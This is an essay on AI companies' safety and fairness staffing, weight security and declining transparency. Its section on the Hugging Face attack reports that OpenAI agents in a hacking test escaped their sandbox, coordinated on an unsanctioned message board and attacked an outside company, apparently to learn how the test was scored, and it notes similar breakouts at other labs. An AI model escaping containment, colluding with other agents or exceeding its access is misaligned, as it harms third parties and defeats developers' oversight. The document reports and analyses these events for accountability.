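OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety staff. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that the company disbanded the team of Miles Brundage, its senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI, when he resigned in October 2024. The blog essay *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed disbanding another team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026, after 16 months.

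Most recently, the Financial Times reported that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. According to the newspaper, OpenAI divided the team's work among existing teams, with different people responsible for biological risks and for hacking. OpenAI denied this, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). It said that its leaders on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

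Constantin points out that both sides agree OpenAI had assigned some of these risks to senior staff in existing teams. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so this isn't evidence that OpenAI reduced its safety work. Who sets those people's priorities matters more. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a separate safety team is useful because nobody pays its members to improve capabilities. OpenAI could keep that advantage if Jain decides what these leaders work on and how the company rewards them, but it would lose much of it if managers with a model to launch made those decisions.

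### What the people who left in 2026 said

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. "Competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety", he wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He said many safety researchers feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop. He thought that just holding AI progress at its current pace could be a win, but that companies lacked legal protection for agreeing to restrain themselves.

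Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years there and at OpenAI. He had worked on pretraining, which is capabilities work, and said he was quitting the industry altogether. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake.

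Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press's questions about Coxon (Huamani, 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*). Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". But it had also removed a pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks (The Straits Times, 2026, *'They're playing with our lives'*).

David Robinson's criticism is the most useful for judging whether safety work has kept pace, because he oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 frontier model launches and helped write its preparedness framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for. In an October essay quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care.

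He mainly criticized OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation.

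OpenAI replied that it made sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", a spokesperson told Reuters. This answers the charge that OpenAI never slows down, but Robinson was complaining about how it works when it hasn't paused training or held back a model.

### How much resignations can prove

People who resign in protest aren't a random sample of a company's staff. Suppose a company has N employees, a fraction q of them think it is reckless, and a fraction s of those people quit and say so in public. The number of public critics is then

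N × q × s

We can't tell from the number of resignations how many employees think a company is reckless. At a company with 5,000 employees, five public critics could mean that 1 percent think so and a tenth of them speak out, or that 10 percent think so and a hundredth of them speak out.

Contracts can make s very small. Kahn reported that departing OpenAI employees had to sign agreements that let the company take back their vested shares if they criticised OpenAI or acknowledged that the clause existed. Altman said he hadn't known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its paperwork. But an unenforced threat can still keep people quiet, and so can loyalty, especially among employees who believe their company is more careful than its rivals.

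Money can also make people more willing to criticise a developer. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article about Robinson, reports that some critics wanted anyone who quits on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and have sold. Disclosure would help readers judge a person's motives but not whether the criticism is true, since someone who no longer needs the salary may feel freer to speak.

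The same article reports that shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers and said they had mishandled sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had led the Mission Alignment team and left in July, objected that OpenAI hadn't said what kind of information justified such a serious step. Without that detail, outsiders can't tell whether the company was enforcing an ordinary security rule or punishing people for raising concerns.

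Leike's testimony is more valuable than Coxon's because it is easier for others to check. Leike made a specific claim about compute, and five other people backed it up. Coxon's judgement that two companies are irresponsible is much broader, and many of the facts that would confirm or refute it are secret.

It also helps when people who stay agree with those who leave. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger responded that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He was criticising the state of his field while still working in it, though he also thought Anthropic was trying its best.

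*Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) reports that other researchers said safety was falling behind in the race for capability. Axios interviewed more than 20 people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic and found researchers and executives divided over the pace of development, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). Some thought people could keep control of much stronger systems, while others wanted to pause training. The concern extends beyond a few people who quit, but nobody has published a staff survey that would show how widely it is shared.

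### Protecting weights and containing tests

A model's weights are data and can be copied. A thief with a copy could run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer could not recall it. The developer can't lock the weights away, because it has to load them onto many machines to serve customers and some staff need to work with them.

Protecting a model's weights takes many layers of security. A developer can encrypt stored copies, restrict who has access, require two people to approve any transfer and watch for unusual behaviour by staff. It also has to trust its chips, software and suppliers. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND identified 38 ways to attack the weights.

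Limiting how fast data can leave a developer's machines is one layer of security against model theft. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At a gigabyte per second, a thief could copy it in about 17 minutes. At a megabyte per second, copying takes more than 11 days, so staff have time to notice. Customers can still get their answers because text takes up little space. But if the business grows until it needs ten times that limit, copying takes only 28 hours, so commercial success can weaken the safeguard even when nobody has neglected it.

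Containing a model during a test is a different problem, because the threat is the model itself. Testers usually run the model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. They need to block routes to the internet, give the model as few permissions as possible, watch what it does and be able to stop it quickly.

Containing a model is hardest when developers are testing its ability to hack, because the skills they want to measure are the ones it would need to escape. A sandbox that held last year's model may not hold this year's. Scaling therefore increases the need for security work, which has to improve with every gain in capability just to provide the same protection.

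### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an unusually automated cyberattack. By the time OpenAI revealed five days later that its own models were responsible, Hugging Face had already gone to the police without knowing who was behind the attack. Booth (2026) recounts in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that OpenAI had been testing the models' ability to exploit vulnerable software when the models hacked the systems around the test, got out and attacked Hugging Face. The immediate consequences were limited, but Booth notes that the same behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

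METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

OpenAI arguably faced something new. Booth reports that observers called this the first real instance of AI escaping human control in the way researchers had long feared. OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of tests and gained unauthorised access to real computers, and Meta later reported something similar. If several developers made the same kind of mistake, perhaps none of them understood the problem well enough.

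But researchers had worried about this general danger for years, and there had also been more specific warnings. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives about the company's security months before the attack, and that the executives ignored them. Executives said the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Independent researchers also found several security flaws at OpenAI, which the company at first dismissed. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

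If that account is right, the incident was novel, but neglect also contributed to it. Few people would have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves on a message board. But a developer can isolate a hacking test properly and take its employees' warnings seriously without predicting that.

If the changes those employees wanted would have stopped the agents, this is among the clearest cases of a release schedule displacing security work. If the agents would have got out anyway, the executives still made a bad decision, but it didn't cause the attack. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, so a court may examine the emails more closely.

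The involvement of several companies doesn't rule out neglect either. In the race model, competition leads every team to cut precautions, so we would expect similar failures at rival developers. Benton thinks Anthropic was partly lucky not to have had an incident as severe as OpenAI's.

### Delays and new safety staff

Some evidence suggests that developers have also slowed or restricted their work for safety reasons. OpenAI delayed a model release over safety concerns in autumn 2026, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). Huamani reports that after the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards. The two companies have also restricted access to some models because of the models' hacking abilities. Even Zarkesh credits Anthropic with delaying a pretraining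 run and moving researchers to safety work.

These decisions are better evidence of commitment than a statement to the press, because they took time and probably cost money. The extra staff also count against the claim that safety work is shrinking in absolute terms. But a team can double in size without getting more chips or more influence over launch decisions.

The timing of the delays also matters. Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022 without waiting for an accident, but much of OpenAI's caution in 2026 came after its agents had attacked another company. This fits Robinson's description of OpenAI's approach as finding the problem and then improving the safeguards. That approach can work well when the first failure is small enough to learn from.

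## Why has fairness work lost ground in companies?

The number of fairness papers at academic conferences more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, but Strauss and colleagues report a decline in company research on bias. Between 2020 and 2023, Google parted with both leaders of its Ethical AI team, and Twitter, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon closed or broke up similar teams.

### The dispute at Google

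The trouble at Google began with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models can be too big. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters, and Switch-C, which Google released about two years later, had 1.57 trillion.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" objected mainly that bigger models need datasets that nobody can properly inspect. A developer that collects text faster than it can describe it builds up "documentation debt", and eventually the dataset is too large to document at all. The paper proposed that developers set a budget for documentation first and collect only as much data as they can document within it.

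They also argued that a huge dataset isn't necessarily diverse. OpenAI built GPT-2's training data from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67 percent of American Reddit users were men and 64 percent were aged 18 to 29. Collecting more pages this way mostly adds more of the same people's views.

The paper also makes an early version of the crowding-out argument. About 26 percent of the papers that Bender and colleagues sampled from three language conferences since 2018 cited BERT. They argued that researchers could have spent this time on smaller, carefully chosen datasets in more languages. They also thought that language models didn't understand language, so much of the effort might lead nowhere. That judgement looks much weaker after several more years of scaling, but the point about undocumented data doesn't depend on it.

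Timnit Gebru and Google give different accounts of what happened next. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces an email from each side. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, wrote that the company needed two weeks to review a paper but received this one a day before its deadline. He said the authors submitted it without waiting for comments, and reviewers then decided that it ignored research on more efficient models and on reducing bias. According to Dean, Gebru said she would leave unless Google met several conditions, including naming everyone it had consulted, and Google accepted her resignation.

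Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before starting it and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for feedback. Two months later, a manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract it. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, adds that Google let her own manager read her a list of objections but told him not to send it to her. According to the list, the paper was too bleak, and Google had "engineered" its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described.

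Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she said, she would leave after a transition. Google ended her employment immediately, citing an angry email in which she had told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference. She says Google fired her.

The two accounts agree that Google wanted the paper withdrawn after its submission and that Gebru set conditions for staying. They disagree about the review. Simonite reports that the paper had already passed Google's internal process. The published version discusses smaller models and tools for measuring energy use, but it also cites web pages that the authors consulted in January 2021. They had therefore revised it since the dispute, so it doesn't show whether Dean's criticisms were fair.

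Within days, more than 1,400 Google employees had signed a protest letter, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). The team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, used automated software to search her emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Google suspended her, then fired her in February 2021. Google said she had removed confidential documents and other employees' private data, according to *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021). Her union was concerned that Google was retaliating against her for supporting Gebru.

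Scaling played some part in the first dispute. Google was already using a large language model in its search engine, and Gebru recalls an executive telling her that product leaders were among those who found the paper unacceptable. But Dean had earlier encouraged her to think about the technology's downsides, and the argument over diversity at Google had been going on for much longer. Mitchell's case has less to do with scaling, since both sides describe a conflict over emails and Gebru's treatment.

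### The teams that companies closed

Companies next cut whole teams. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) describes most of these cuts, and Reuters (2023) reported the last one.

| Date | Company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Meta | Disbanded its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people and moved most of them to product teams |
| October 2022 | Microsoft | Cut its ethics and society team to about 7 people, from a peak of about 30 in 2020 |
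| November 2022 | Twitter | Closed the team that worked on making its algorithms fairer and more transparent |
| March 2023 | Microsoft | Closed what remained of the ethics and society team |
| March 2023 | Amazon | Laid off the ethical AI unit at Twitch, its streaming service |
| November 2023 | Meta | Moved most of its Responsible AI team to generative AI and some to AI infrastructure |

The Financial Times also reported cuts at Google, which called the claims inaccurate and said it was still investing in responsible AI.

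Closing a team doesn't always mean doing less of its work. Microsoft told Bove that it still had "hundreds" of people working on AI ethics, and Meta said it wanted its staff closer to product development. An ethicist inside a product team may hear about a problem earlier, but will probably report to a manager with a launch date. A former Microsoft employee said in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* that product staff often didn't know how to apply the company's AI principles, and that the ethics team's job had been to show them.

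### Deadlines and layoffs

The best evidence that deadlines hurt fairness work is a recording from Microsoft. In it, John Montgomery, a vice-president for AI, told the team after the October 2022 cut that the company's top executives wanted to take OpenAI's latest models and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed". He said this was why much of the team was moving elsewhere. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he replied that the pressures hadn't changed.

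The dates support him. Microsoft made that cut about three months before it announced 10,000 layoffs, so the layoffs can explain at most the loss of the last seven people.

The remaining staff were examining products built on OpenAI's models. They had warned that Bing Image Creator could imitate living artists almost perfectly, and suggested blocking artists' names from prompts. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in several countries without blocking the names, though Microsoft says it made other changes in response.

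Microsoft had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. At that rate, a one-month delay in gaining a point would cost about $167 million in revenue. A small team that can delay a launch could therefore cost a company far more than its salaries, which gives managers racing against competitors a reason to remove it even when money is plentiful.

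Microsoft wanted to sell models that OpenAI had already scaled up, and to do so before its rivals did. Scaling contributed by creating a product worth rushing to market, but no one at Microsoft seems to have taken the team's computing chips.

General layoffs explain more at other companies. Bove reports that technology companies had cut more than 300,000 jobs since the start of 2022, in ethics and in other areas. VentureBeat reported that when Meta laid off 13 percent of its workforce in November 2022, it also cut a 50-person machine-learning research team, including 17 people who worked on chip design and compilers. That kind of work helps companies scale AI. Twitter cut its ethics team at the start of layoffs that Gizmodo expected to affect around half the staff.

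But Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team before those layoffs, and a year later it moved most of its Responsible AI staff to generative AI. TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* notes that the company had laid off some of the Responsible AI staff earlier that year. Financial pressure may determine how many jobs a company cuts, but managers still choose which ones. Meta's choices are consistent with wanting more people to work on its new products.

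A shift of attention towards catastrophic risk does not explain these closures well. The open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI research, which brought that risk to a much wider audience, appeared on March 29, 2023. By then, Twitter and Microsoft had closed their teams and Meta had closed one of its two. The companies mostly moved the staff they kept to product work, not to research on catastrophic risk.

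### Political pressure

Politics may have contributed to the cuts to Twitter's ethics team soon after Elon Musk took over the company. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team, said people misunderstood such work as part of a "woke liberal agenda" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2023). Former employees said the team had been researching political bias, and that this research could have helped social media companies avoid penalising people unfairly for their views, so Musk might have been expected to value it. But he was also cutting staff throughout the company, so it is hard to tell how much the team's reputation contributed to the cuts.

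Government pressure came later. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer focus on issues such as bias and disinformation. Days earlier, at a summit in Paris, US vice-president JD Vance had called for less AI regulation.

The US government's own documents show its change of direction. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) announced a group of outside organisations that would help the government's standards agency support "safe and trustworthy" AI. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a republished WIRED article, reports that in a new agreement sent to members in March 2025, the agency dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological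 bias".

President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", went further by requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. It described diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideology that distorts a model's answers.

In May 2026, NIST dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name and listed six groups to do its work. One restarts earlier work on chemical and biological security. Another has "Bias Effects" in its name, but its description covers misinformation, leaked information, faulty reasoning and attacks on models used for intelligence analysis, and doesn't mention discrimination. A group that assesses AI's risks and impacts could still cover discrimination. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members may publicly describe their role only in a prescribed statement and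 must submit opinion articles for clearance, so they will find it hard to object publicly to the new priorities.

This is close to what we would expect from political pressure. The US government removed both safety and fairness language in 2025, but by 2026 some security work had an explicit place again and fairness didn't. Britain's decision means either that the pressure extended beyond the United States or that the British government had its own reasons.

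None of this can explain why companies closed teams in 2022 and 2023, but it could make them slower to rebuild, particularly if they sell to the US government. Legislators have also delayed some rules against discrimination by AI systems, which gives companies less legal reason to hire people to look for it.

### Do safety and fairness researchers compete?

Safety and fairness researchers both think companies invest too much in capabilities, so they might be expected to work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (December 2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller tried to measure how often the two groups collaborate.

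They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, without the 2025 editions of NeurIPS and ICML. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model also judged relevant. This left 6,442 papers, and each received a score:

Score = safety keywords / (safety keywords + ethics keywords)

Roytburg and Miller scored each paper from 0 (purely about ethics) to 1 (purely about safety). They found 2,874 safety papers and 2,959 ethics papers, but only 609 in between. They then scored authors in the same way and mapped the collaborations among the 4,564 who had at least two papers. About 83 percent of these collaborations were between authors in the same camp.

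That figure probably exaggerates the divide. Authors' labels come from the same papers that connect them, so when two people write a safety paper together, both of their labels shift toward safety. Also, 51 percent of the authors in the network had a mixed record, which suggests that the two communities aren't closed to each other.

Another headline result is even weaker. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lay on 88 percent of the shortest routes between the camps, but the figure was still 86 percent when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels. A few well-connected people hold most such networks together. Shuffling made a clearer difference to the share of safety and ethics pairs within five steps of each other, which was 16.9 percent with the real labels and 21.5 percent with shuffled ones. So the two groups do seem to work apart, though perhaps less than the 83 percent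 figure suggests.

Some ethics researchers think the separation is harmful because the safety agenda takes money, talent and attention away from their own work. They argue that worrying about a possible future catastrophe postpones justice for people AI systems already harm, many of them from marginalised groups. Their critics reply that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague for an engineer to act on.

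Others argue that the two groups have more to gain from working together. Researchers from both groups supported the 2023 call for a pause, and some of their methods overlap. A fairness auditor could use interpretability tools to find out why a model treats two demographic groups differently. Safety researchers who want models to follow human values could borrow ethics researchers' methods for involving the people a system affects.

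The distraction argument is easiest to test where there are counts, and the counts give it little support. In Silva's count of conference papers, safety's share rose steeply while the share for ethics held steady. If safety papers displaced others, those were mostly on subjects other than ethics. The argument is stronger for government institutes and official reports, which can cover only a limited number of subjects. Britain's institute dropped bias but kept its work on security, and the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* also dropped bias.

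### When improving one goal worsens another

A model can also become less fair without anyone cutting the fairness budget. In its 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI reports that training a model to do better on one responsible AI goal can make it worse on another.

Differential privacy is the best example. Developers add random noise during training so that nobody can work out whether a particular person's record was in the data. The same noise can hide the patterns of a small group. If two hospitals each add noise of about 10 cases to the number they share, a hospital with 1,000 cases is off by about 1 percent, while one with 50 cases is off by about 20 percent.

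Wasif and colleagues found a similar problem in a 2025 study of federated learning, in which institutions train a shared model without pooling their data. When they strengthened the privacy protections on a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, its accuracy fell by 14.8 percentage points. Hospitals with less data fared worse, and their missed diagnoses rose by 21.4 percent.

The trade-offs can depend on which property developers try to improve. Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024), also cited by Stanford HAI, trained image classifiers on four sets of face data and tried to improve one property at a time. Differential privacy reduced fairness and explainability. Training for fairness improved it on only one dataset, the most unbalanced, and reduced explainability and robustness on all four. Showing the model more varied images improved robustness with only a small loss of fairness.

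These studies used narrow systems, and the clearest fairness losses came from privacy methods. None tested whether safety training makes a frontier model less fair. Bender and colleagues did describe how a measure meant to make a model safer could also make it less fair. The developers of one large dataset discarded every web page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. This probably removed a lot of pornography, but also pages written by and for LGBTQ people.

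More computing power can sometimes ease the conflict. In the federated learning study, two methods that protected privacy with encryption instead of noise kept the model's fairness more stable, but they needed two to three times as much computing power.

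## Are developers disclosing less than before?

The most detailed record of what AI companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities publish. The average company scored 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in December 2025, the latest edition as of early December 2026. The latest scores describe companies' flagship models as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so they don't cover anything that happened in 2026.

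### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, with one point for each "yes". Of the 100 questions, 34 covered what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 covered the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 covered what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. Companies earn points for disclosure rather than good behaviour, so one that reports its energy use gets the point however much energy it used.

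Seven companies answered the questions in a report, which could include information they had never published. For the other six, the researchers searched for public information with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each answer separately. They agreed 89 percent of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then challenge their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost 10 points. A score therefore partly reflects how much effort a company put into the index.

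### How much of the fall is real

| Company | 2025 score | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Fell by less than 10 |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New |
| Meta | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | 26 | New |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | 14 | New |
| xAI | 14 | New |

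The overall average fell by 17 points, but the nine companies scored in both editions lost only 5 or 6 points on average. About half of the overall fall comes from adding four newcomers, which averaged 21.5. Among the nine, big gains at IBM and Writer partly offset the decline at the other seven, which lost about 14 points on average.

Even for the same nine companies, the scores aren't strictly comparable, because Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 questions unchanged. They wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36, often making them stricter. For example, in 2024 a company could earn a point for saying its model was capable of "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have after the first stage of training. A few questions became easier, such as one that now requires a company to name only its five largest sources of each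 kind of data.

The share of companies that submitted reports when researchers contacted them also fell, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 scored about twice as high as those that didn't. Anthropic and Mistral wrote reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which may explain part of the fall in their scores, although declining to write a report is also a way of disclosing less.

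The earlier rise should be read with the same caution. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 questions as in 2023, but companies submitted their own reports. Many of the gains were real disclosures, which companies made because the researchers asked.

Six companies appear in all three editions, and their average score was 7 points higher in 2025 than in 2023. AI21 Labs gained 41 points and Amazon gained 27, while OpenAI lost 13 and Meta lost 23. Meta and OpenAI went from being the most transparent of the six in 2023 to the least transparent in 2025. Two of the most important developers clearly became more secretive, but transparency doesn't seem to have collapsed in general.

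### What companies stopped disclosing

The clearest evidence of a decline comes from questions asked in both 2024 and 2025. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI disclosed that Microsoft Azure supplied its computing power. Neither company answered the same question in 2025. Amazon had published a policy for telling customers about new model versions and giving them time to switch, but it did not publish one for its newer models.

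Some reductions in disclosure are visible only in the documents on which the scores are based. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 explained how reviewers and automated systems detected misuse, and when the company would warn or ban a user. The o3 system card gave much less detail about enforcement. Meta's technical report for Llama 2 listed the kinds of harmful content the model should avoid, but Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

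Other cases are less clear. Meta lost a point because it stopped disclosing how many chips it used, but it did disclose the chip type and total hours of use, which arguably reveal more about the size of a training run. Mistral lost a point because its new flagship had closed weights, which is a change of business strategy as well as a loss of transparency. Wan and colleagues present these cases as examples, so the cases can't show how common such losses were.

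### Does scale explain the secrecy?

If scaling makes companies secretive, frontier developers should disclose less than companies with modest models. In some areas they do:

| Area | IBM | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 100% | 25% | 8% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Computing power and its environmental effects | 100% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 22% | 11% |
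| Risks | 100% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 80% | 80% | 80% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 80% | 100% | 60% | 80% | 40% | 60% |

Anthropic and OpenAI matched IBM on safeguards but disclosed nothing about computing power. In general, developers disclosed the least about computing power for the models that probably used the most.

IBM also has less to lose from disclosure. It estimated that one of its Granite models cost $10 million to build, including $2 million for the final pretraining run. Writer estimated that its model cost $7–8 million. A frontier developer would learn little from how either company built a model on that budget.

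But some smaller companies are just as secretive. Mistral and Midjourney scored zero on the 34 questions about what goes into a model. Still, no frontier developer has a high score. The five in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, all scored between 31 and 46.

Wan and colleagues think the spread in scores mainly reflects how much priority each company gives to transparency, because companies facing similar pressures behave so differently. This is plausible but doesn't explain why the priorities differ. The three highest scorers sell mainly to other businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it and may ask harder questions than ordinary users do. But Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses, and it scored only 39. Thirteen companies are too few to separate the effects of scale, customers and company priorities.

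*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) provides similar evidence from models that anyone can download. It found that whether a model's documentation mentioned safety depended more on who developed the model than on how popular it was. This fits the idea that company habits matter and suggests that more users don't by themselves lead to better documentation.

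### Fewer research papers from companies

Frontier developers once disclosed a lot about their methods in academic papers. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences has fallen notably since peaking between 2018 and 2021. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports a similar decline after 2020 in the share of papers funded by large technology companies.

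AI conferences have grown so much since 2020 that companies could have published more papers even as their share fell. Companies may also have moved to blog posts and preprints, which are quicker and cheaper to publish. But those formats don't go through a conference's peer review, and companies choose what to put in them.

The papers that companies still publish document their methods better than before, and began to catch up with academic papers around 2018. This could be a result of selection rather than greater transparency. If companies keep their commercially sensitive research secret, the research they do publish will be closer to ordinary academic work and easier to share in full.

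### Test results that outsiders can't compare

Companies disclose much more about what their models can do than about what might go wrong. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published capability test results, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch.

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index looked at whether developers reported results on standard benchmarks, which let outsiders compare models. It covered seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, and nine benchmarks each for capabilities and responsible AI. Developers reported 36 of 63 possible results on capabilities and 5 of 63 on responsible AI. Three of those five were for Claude Opus 4.5, and four models had no responsible AI results.

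Developers may have run tests that they didn't report. Stanford HAI notes that they carry out their own evaluations and hire people to attack their models, but rarely report the results in a form that outsiders can compare. Some of the benchmarks also date from 2021 or 2024 and may be too easy for current models. Fairness is especially hard to reduce to one score, because a measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a medical one. Ren and colleagues also found that a high score on some safety benchmarks mostly shows that a model is capable.

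Developers agreed on a set of capability benchmarks because good scores help sell models, but they have had no similar reason to agree on fairness tests. Without a standard test, it is harder to tell whether fairness has improved from one model to the next.

### Late, missing and very long system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 well before its model card and technical report, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. A delay matters even if the model card is thorough, because people use the model before outsiders can check the tests.

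By 2026, overlong documents were a bigger problem than missing ones. In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards containing about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or about two hours of reading at 250 words a minute. xAI's Grok 4.6, from August 2026, was the first Grok model with extensive documentation.

The longer documents cover subjects that companies would once have kept internal. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report, has sections on independent testing and on whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses unreleased models. But Anthropic decides what to redact, and it withheld much of the most informative evidence from the public version of an outside assessment by METR that November.

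Leading developers publish more about safety tests than they used to, which is evidence against a simple decline in disclosure. But length is a poor measure of openness. Campsie and colleagues found the cards hard to compare because companies ran different tests, or ran the same test under different conditions.

A longer system card doesn't necessarily disclose more about training data. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, describes GPT-5.2's data in terms that would fit almost any large language model: public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers.

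### Do companies' reasons for secrecy hold up?

Companies most often cite competition as their reason for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 questions, Anthropic gave the same explanation, that the information was proprietary and withholding it protected "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google gave more specific reasons. For example, it argued that rivals could work out its approach by combining figures for computing power and model size with other details.

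This is a good explanation for secrecy about computing power, and even about energy. Meta disclosed that pretraining Llama 4 took 7.38 million hours on chips rated at 700 watts, which comes to about 5.2 million kilowatt-hours. A rival that knew only the energy figure and the type of chip could calculate the computing time.

But competition doesn't explain everything that companies withhold. Google, Amazon, Meta and others did not say whether they would remove a person's data from their training data on request, and it is hard to see how a rival could exploit the answer. In 2026, OpenAI published pretraining losses, which gave its rivals more information than the name of its cloud provider would have. So a company can accept some competitive harm when it sees a reason to.

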